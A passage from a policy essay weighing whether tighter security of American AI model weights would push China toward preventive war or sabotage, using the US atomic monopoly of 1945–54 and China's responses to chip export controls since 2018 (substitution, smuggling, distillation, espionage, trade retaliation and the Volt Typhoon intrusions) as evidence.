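Writers still disagree about whether moral or military reasons did more to keep the United States from starting a preventive war. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, gives Americans' strong moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason. The historian Marc Trachtenberg puts more weight on the military balance. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), whose title refers to a nuclear advantage that was bound to shrink, he finds that talk of preventive war was surprisingly common in the American government between 1949 and 1954,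 and that officials became more willing to risk a wider war as American forces grew. In *Making Grand Strategy* (1999), he adds that the rearmament begun in late 1950 took about two years to shift the balance, too late for Truman to benefit.

Trachtenberg had not expected to find so much interest in preventive war. *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) collects reviews of his later essays. Richard Betts praises him for admitting that his research had changed his mind, but thinks he makes too little of the difference between preventive and preemptive war. Robert Jervis doubts that leaders are as consistent as Trachtenberg's account makes them, since they often improvise and contradict themselves. Both cautions apply here. A general who wanted permission to strike when Soviet bombers were about to take off was not asking for a preventive war, and a president who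 listened to such proposals was not necessarily close to accepting them.

If the United States rejected preventive war because of moral aversion, the case is reassuring about other democracies but is little evidence about China. A state with a clearer advantage than Truman had might have attacked if the military balance was the deciding factor.

### The return of the idea under Eisenhower

The Soviet hydrogen bomb test of August 1953 revived the debate over preventive war. The United States was much better armed than in 1950, but it could expect to become far more vulnerable within a few years. In *Causes of War*, Stephen Van Evera calls this combination of present advantage and coming danger a window. He argues that windows lead to war by making states attack early, rush their diplomacy or lose faith in agreements. He tests the idea on Japan in 1940–41, Germany in 1933–45 and the United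 States in 1950–54. Of the three, only the United States did not start a major war.

In 1953 a committee under James Doolittle, a retired Air Force general, proposed giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms and attacking if it refused. Gilbert describes the proposal in *Preempt or Prevent*, drawing on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb. President Eisenhower did not adopt the proposal, but he did not dismiss its logic. In a memorandum that September to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, he wrote that if deterrence became too expensive to keep up, the United States might have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment.

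In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately bringing about a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a serious threat. Army chief of staff Matthew Ridgway objected strongly. Three months later Eisenhower told reporters that he would not even listen to anyone who seriously proposed preventive war, although the study group had briefed him on the idea. By the end of the year official policy had again ruled out preventive war. *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) follows the question to 1955, when Soviet nuclear weapons were starting to make an American attack far more dangerous for the United States.

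### What each side did about its weakness

The Soviet Union responded to being shut out by spying and by starting a crash program to build its own bomb. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a committee that could claim almost unlimited labor and materials. The Soviets also rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, partly because its inspections would have opened their closed society to outsiders. They did not attack the United States to stop it from building more bombs.

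Soviet restraint is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union had hardly any means of striking the United States. Its bombers could have reached American cities only on one-way flights, and until 1949 it had no atomic bombs for them to carry. China today could attack American data centers with missiles or cyberattacks. Stalin did use coercion where he was stronger. In June 1948, while the United States still had its atomic monopoly, he blocked the land routes to West Berlin, which lay deep inside Soviet-occupied Germany. A state that is behind in a technology may therefore apply pressure elsewhere without attacking that technology.

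The United States was the country that discussed a preventive attack. In terms of the commitment problem, it was the declining state because its monopoly was bound to end, and the theft hastened that decline. But the Americans who wanted war were reacting mostly to the growth of Soviet power, which would have happened without the theft. Nitze's team did not mention espionage in its discussion of preventive war, and Truman had no serious plan to punish the theft with force. The case shows that losing a lead can give a state a motive to attack, which is a reason for the leading state to protect its secrets, but it does not show that the theft nearly caused a war.

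The theft did make relations worse. The exposure of a Soviet spy ring in Canada in early 1946 helped persuade Congress to stop sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. Fuchs's confession in January 1950 came too late, Holloway notes, to affect Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, but supporters of the weapon used the confession to demand faster work. Their argument was partly mistaken, since the stolen ideas were leading the Soviets astray.

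Whether theft reduced the overall danger depends on how much risk it removed by shortening the American monopoly and how much it added by increasing hostility. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an American preventive attack was 2% for each year of the monopoly, and that theft ended the monopoly 18 months early. The theft then removed about 3 percentage points of risk. If the added hostility raised the annual risk of war by 1 point for the next four years, it added about 4 points, and the theft made war slightly more likely. A small change in either annual risk would reverse the result.

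### The monopoly without the spies

Suppose the Soviet Union had needed another 18 months to test its first bomb, in line with the congressional estimate.

| Date | What happened | With a Soviet test 18 months later |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Stalin orders a crash program | No change |
| June 1948 | The Soviet Union blockades West Berlin; the United States has about 50 bombs | No change |
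| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb; the United States has about 170 | The American monopoly continues |
| January 1950 | Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb | Probably a later decision |
| April 1950 | Nitze's team recommends rapid rearmament | Less urgency |
| June 1950 | North Korea invades South Korea with Stalin's approval; the United States has about 300 bombs | Stalin might have refused |
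| November 1950 | Chinese forces drive the Americans back in Korea | The United States still has a monopoly |
| February 1951 | The Korean War continues | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |

If the spies saved the Soviets only 12 months, then without them the first Soviet test would have come in August 1950, before China entered the Korean War. If they saved 18 months or more, the United States would have suffered its worst defeat in Korea while it was still the only country with atomic weapons. Truman would then have been under great pressure to use that advantage before it disappeared, and this is the strongest version of the claim that the spies kept the peace.

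He probably still would not have attacked the Soviet Union. In late 1950 the few bombs the Soviets actually had held him back less than his worries about a Soviet advance into Western Europe, the alarm of his allies, and using up weapons he might need for a larger war. All of these worries would have restrained him during a longer monopoly too.

The spies may have helped bring about the Korean War, which killed millions of people. Historians often list the Soviet bomb among the reasons Stalin approved the invasion in early 1950, along with the communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea. The bomb may have made Stalin bolder, but nobody can say how much it mattered, since the other reasons might have been enough.

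The Americans would also have felt no deadline, because they did not know how close the Soviets were to a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first one. The theft ended the monopoly before the United States realized it was about to end, and American investigators began to suspect Fuchs only around the time of the Soviet test. A leading state that discovered a theft earlier, while the thief was still working to exploit it, would have more time to consider an attack.

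### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

For the first half of its monopoly, the United States had very few atomic bombs. Official figures released later show 9 in 1946 and 13 in 1947. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the early bombs as crude weapons of more than 5,000 pounds, and specialists needed many hours to assemble each one. The monopoly was therefore less of an opportunity than Hall had feared. An AI developer does not have to build each copy of a new model separately, so it could use a lead more quickly, within the limits of its chip supply.

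Soviet armies in the middle of Europe also deterred the United States before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. China has no comparable hold over America's allies, but it has nuclear weapons that can reach American cities. An American president who wanted to exploit a lead in AI would have more to fear from China than Truman had from the Soviet Union in 1948.

American intelligence was also too poor to support the quick, clean strike that Anderson imagined. According to Holloway, even the 1949 Soviet test might have stayed secret if the United States had not finished a system for detecting distant nuclear explosions in time. Large data centers are visible to satellites, which makes a strike on them more practical today.

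Atomic secrets also kept their value much longer than stolen AI models do. A bomb design stolen in 1945 still worked in 1949, and one successful theft was enough to help end the American monopoly for good. Because stolen models soon go out of date, better security could restore an AI leader's advantage even after a theft, as it could not for the United States once Moscow had the bomb's design.

Finally, the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, so Truman and Stalin did not have to rely on the claims of scientists or companies. No government has comparable evidence that AI can give one country dominance over another. But a single dramatic demonstration could provide it, and the rival would then have to decide quickly whether to attack preventively, a question the United States debated for nine years.

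## How China has responded to being denied technology

The United States has been withholding technology from China since 2018, so China's conduct since then is more direct evidence than anything from the 1940s. In April 2018, Washington barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment. ZTE almost stopped operating before President Trump lifted the ban that July. Washington restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 cut the company off from chips that foreign factories made with American tools. The broadest controls, issued on October 7, 2022, covered the advanced chips used for AI and the machines that make them.

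Chip controls are in one way a harsher form of denial than securing model weights. A country that can't steal a model can still build its own, but without enough chips it can't build a frontier model or run a stolen one widely. The chip controls have not provoked an attack, which suggests that being shut out is not enough to provoke one.

### State money and self-reliance

Beijing was subsidizing chips well before the controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, then added 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $48 billion) in 2024. Anthropic cites the early start as evidence that the controls didn't create China's drive for self-sufficiency. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on China's latest five-year plan, also traces the country's high-tech ambitions back decades. But the 2024 round was about as large as the first two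 combined, and the controls gave Chinese companies that had preferred foreign chips a strong reason to buy local ones.

China's efforts to replace the technology it was denied have had mixed results. In August 2023, three years after losing its foreign suppliers, Huawei returned to the market with a phone built around an advanced Chinese-made chip. It is much further behind in AI chips. Anthropic, which supports the export controls, cites a projection, based on company plans, that Huawei's output will provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

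Beijing has also turned away some of the American chips it could have had. In July 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Within weeks, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and discouraged companies from buying the chip. China has also ordered few of the better H200s now on offer. If Beijing thought it was about to lose a decisive race, it would probably take every chip it could get, so it seems to be planning for a long competition.

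### Smuggled chips and rented computers

Chinese companies have evaded the controls on a large scale. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought roughly 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. On the same day, Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, one of the models the network had been smuggling.

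Other companies have used restricted chips without importing them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. American rules did not clearly forbid this. In November 2026, the United States extended its restrictions to overseas data centers with Chinese customers.

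### Espionage and recruitment

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers between May 2022 and April 2023. He founded an AI company in China while still working at Google, and he applied to a Shanghai government program that recruits talent from abroad. An American jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

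Ding started copying files five months before the broad chip controls, and Chinese industrial espionage is much older. The controls may have made stolen designs more valuable, but it is hard to tell how much of the spying they caused.

Recruitment is easier to connect to the controls. Reuters found that a Chinese program was offering foreign-trained chip specialists signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000). In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former engineers of the Dutch company ASML, had built a prototype of the machine that makes the most advanced chips. Only ASML sells such machines, and it has never been allowed to ship one to China. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for one.

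### Copying models through public interfaces

Distillation is the response most relevant to model weights, because it bypasses the developer's security. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes it as one way Chinese developers have tried to make up for their shortage of computing power.

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since late 2024. The companies allegedly bought access through a gray market of resellers, which hid where the requests came from. The agencies say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They call this practice, known as distillation, the core of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling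 models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot three weeks after the advisory.

The advisory cannot be right that DeepSeek had copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, because neither model came out until later that year. It also offers little public evidence that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development rather than a useful shortcut. Anthropic, which has also complained about distillation, says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent.

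China rejected the charge the next day. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*. The spokesperson also promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies.

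This is the closest thing to an official Chinese statement about what would happen if the United States closed off its models. The ministry did not specify the countermeasures, but its powers are over trade and investment. The ministry also made the threat over distillation, which Beijing can publicly defend as normal business. It could hardly make the same threat over American companies' efforts to stop theft of the models themselves.

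### Retaliation through trade

In trade, China has often answered a particular American measure within days.

| American measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| October 7, 2022: controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines | Complaint to the World Trade Organization in December; in May 2023, a ban on the American company Micron's chips in critical infrastructure |
| October 17, 2023: tighter chip controls | Three days later, export licenses for graphite, used in batteries |
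| December 2, 2024: limits on memory chips for AI, and 140 more companies blacklisted | The next day, a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2, 2025: high tariffs on most countries | Two days later, export licenses for seven rare earths |
| September 29, 2025: blacklist extended to subsidiaries of listed companies | Ten days later, controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign products containing Chinese ones |

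China had already required export licenses for gallium and germanium in the summer of 2023, soon after the Netherlands announced limits on exports of chipmaking machines. It produces nearly all the world's gallium, which is used in radar and fast electronics. It also refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

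China imposed the April 2025 licensing requirements in response to US tariffs, rather than to being denied technology. They did the most immediate damage of any of these measures, and a shortage of magnets closed a Ford factory in Chicago for a week that May.

The pressure led Washington to suspend its rule on subsidiaries for a year in November 2025, and Beijing suspended its October controls in return. On November 9, 2026, a day before its own suspension would have ended, China extended it by only two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the extension as preserving part of the deal between the two presidents. The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is also suspended until January 27, 2027, but American military users still can't buy them, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control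 on strategic metals* (2026). The April 2025 licensing requirements remain in force.

Trade pressure has advantages over sabotage for Beijing. China can raise or lower the pressure, explain the measures publicly, and trade them for concessions, but it can't easily offer to stop sabotaging training runs if it denies doing so. This leverage may not last, because the United States has been paying for new mines and magnet factories since the 2025 shortages. If the United States no longer needed Chinese minerals, Beijing would have one less peaceful way to respond.

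### Footholds in American infrastructure

The Chinese activity that looks most like preparation for sabotage is the work of Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers who have broken into American power, water, transport and communications networks. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from CISA, the NSA and the FBI, concludes that the hackers work for the Chinese state and are preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war.

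The agencies based this on what the hackers did after breaking in. Spies usually collect documents, but these hackers mostly stole passwords, came back to check that the passwords still worked, and looked for a way into the systems that run physical equipment. In one case they reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

The campaign has continued. Federal authorities disrupted a China-backed operation that had for years used hijacked household and office devices against key industries and government agencies (Jones, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, 2026). In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the threat research unit of the American telecom company Lumen, said it had notified hundreds of organizations targeted by Volt Typhoon. One of its researchers told Kapko that the hackers could rebuild their chain of hijacked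 devices in under two minutes (*Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, 2026). *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, finds that American attempts at deterrence have not changed China's behavior.

Most of the evidence links these break-ins to Taiwan. The hackers' early targets included Guam, an American island in the Pacific with bases that would be important in a war over Taiwan. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) describes the campaign as preparation for such a war. The timing also fits poorly with a response to the chip controls. By early 2024 the hackers had been inside some networks for at least five years, so they got in before Washington blacklisted Huawei.

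China normally denies responsibility for the Volt Typhoon hacks of U.S. infrastructure. Its officials have blamed a criminal group, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. A possible exception was a December 2024 meeting in Geneva, where Chinese officials linked the hacks to growing American support for Taiwan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. Their remarks were indirect, but most of the Americans present took them as an admission and a warning. The account comes from unnamed sources, none of whom is reported to have mentioned chips or AI.

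As of April 2025, the hackers had not disrupted anything, according to Cyber Daily's *China admits to being behind Volt Typhoon cyber activity* (2025). Chinese actors have caused disruption or damage in a few cases, but those concerned other disputes. For several days in March 2015, a flood of traffic hampered GitHub, an American software site that hosted tools for evading China's internet censorship. Researchers traced the traffic to the censorship system. In 2025 a Taiwanese court imprisoned the Chinese captain of a cargo ship for deliberately damaging an undersea cable, though it did not establish that Beijing had ordered the damage.

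Volt Typhoon still affects the risk to AI projects, whatever its original purpose. Preparation is the slow part of sabotage, and a state that is already inside an electricity company's network doesn't need years to prepare to cut off a data center. In the attack formula, these footholds raise the chance that sabotage would succeed, however well AI companies protect their own networks. They would be just as useful to China if its spies could still steal models.

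### Whether Beijing sees AGI as a matter of survival

Chinese officials describe the American controls as an attempt to hold their country back. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "containment, encirclement and suppression". In its reply on distillation, the Commerce Ministry referred to American "technological hegemony" and an attempt to monopolize computing power.

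The tone is aggrieved but also confident. Chen and Li quote Liu Wei, a Beijing professor, who says China's rapid progress has made Americans anxious about their lead. They also report that, by one industry tracker's count, four of the world's five most-used models in early September were Chinese. State media have good reason to present China as winning, so this coverage is weak evidence of what its leaders privately fear.

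Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that treating AI only as a technological rivalry could deprive China and the United States of a rare area of possible cooperation. Her essay opens a Tsinghua collection in which Lu Chuanying finds that the two countries' paths to AGI diverge.

Many foreign specialists also doubt that Beijing is racing for AGI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology (Chan, 2026). AEI's *China's AI Strategy* points to an April 2025 study session of the Politburo, China's top leadership, which stressed self-reliance and practical applications. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers talk less about AGI as a turning point in history, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's founder, Liang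 Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. An article in The Wire China argues that the race to AGI is really between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to oppose regulation.

Others disagree. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that China is pursuing both AGI and the wide use of AI, and is trying several routes to AGI, including brain-inspired systems and robots that learn from the physical world. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group, says the government's August 2025 AI plan included goals linked to AGI in its benchmarks for national modernization.

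Stokes, writing for CNAS, considered four interpretations of what is happening in China and found that none was enough by itself. He calls Beijing's approach a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

Stokes's conclusion fits the evidence best, because a government can fund AGI research without believing its survival depends on the result. None of these accounts describes Chinese leaders as thinking second place would be fatal. The most apocalyptic language comes from Washington. Chen and Li quote Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this".

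These attitudes suggest that V, the term in the attack formula for the loss China expects from falling behind, is fairly low now. But most of the evidence on Chinese views dates from before the summer of 2026, when American employees began warning that their companies were close to automating AI research.

### Why the past may be a poor guide

Since 2018 China has responded to technology controls with substitution, evasion, theft and trade pressure. That counts against the idea that China turns to force whenever the United States denies it technology, but eight years is a short time to judge a rare event. If denial created a 30% chance each year that China would sabotage an American technology project, the chance of eight years without sabotage would be 0.7^8, or about 6%, so a risk that high is unlikely. With a yearly chance of 10%, it would be 0.9^8, or 43%, so eight years without sabotage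 would be unsurprising. Even a 30% yearly risk would leave a 24% chance of no sabotage in the four years since the broad chip controls. The calculation also assumes that any sabotage would have been detected, which is uncertain because good covert sabotage looks like an accident.

The controls also had many gaps. Chinese companies could buy weaker chips, smuggle better ones or rent them abroad, and the US government sometimes relaxed its rules. Chinese models stayed only months behind the best American ones. No American lead looked permanent, so Beijing never had to choose between accepting domination and using force.

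More importantly, American AI companies have never had security good enough to stop a capable state, so China may have kept the option of stealing a model throughout these years. Nobody outside the two governments knows how much that option contributed to its patience. Because the chip controls cut off a legal supply, China's response to them is only indirect evidence of how it would react to losing covert access.

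China has also had time to adapt. Huawei took three years to recover from losing its foreign chips, and Beijing could wait because its rivals were improving at a familiar pace. If automated research widened the American lead within months, a new chip factory or a dispute over minerals would come too late to help China.

These are good reasons not to extend the pattern to a world where AI research is automated, but they matter less for the next year or two. As long as chips are available and the lead remains short, securing the weights would remove one of China's options and leave it most of the ones it has been using.

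### What a turn toward sabotage would look like

Actions that slow American AI without giving China anything to use would be a warning sign that China was turning to sabotage. More theft or distillation would not be, because a state that copies American models benefits from their progress.

| Chinese conduct | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| More smuggling, distillation or attempts to steal weights | China still expects to keep up |
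| New limits on minerals, followed by talks | Coercion of the kind already in use |
| Long delays in transformers for AI data centers but not for other customers | Coercion or quiet sabotage |
| Intruders who reach a data center's cooling or power controls and copy nothing | Preparation for sabotage |
| Altered training data or code at one or more developers | Sabotage already under way |

In Geneva, Chinese officials reportedly linked the infrastructure break-ins to Taiwan. If they began to link them to chip controls or superintelligence, or named a stage of American AI research that China would not tolerate, the evidence connecting the break-ins to technology denial would be much stronger.

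The location of a foothold may not reveal its purpose. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon already targets energy companies and IT firms, so finding it in a utility that supplies an AI data center would by itself be weak evidence that it was targeting AI. Virginia, for example, has both the world's largest concentration of data centers and the world's largest naval base, so investigators who found Chinese hackers in the state's power grid would have to work out which of the two they were there for. A series of similar intrusions at utilities that supply large AI sites but have no important military customers would be clearer evidence.
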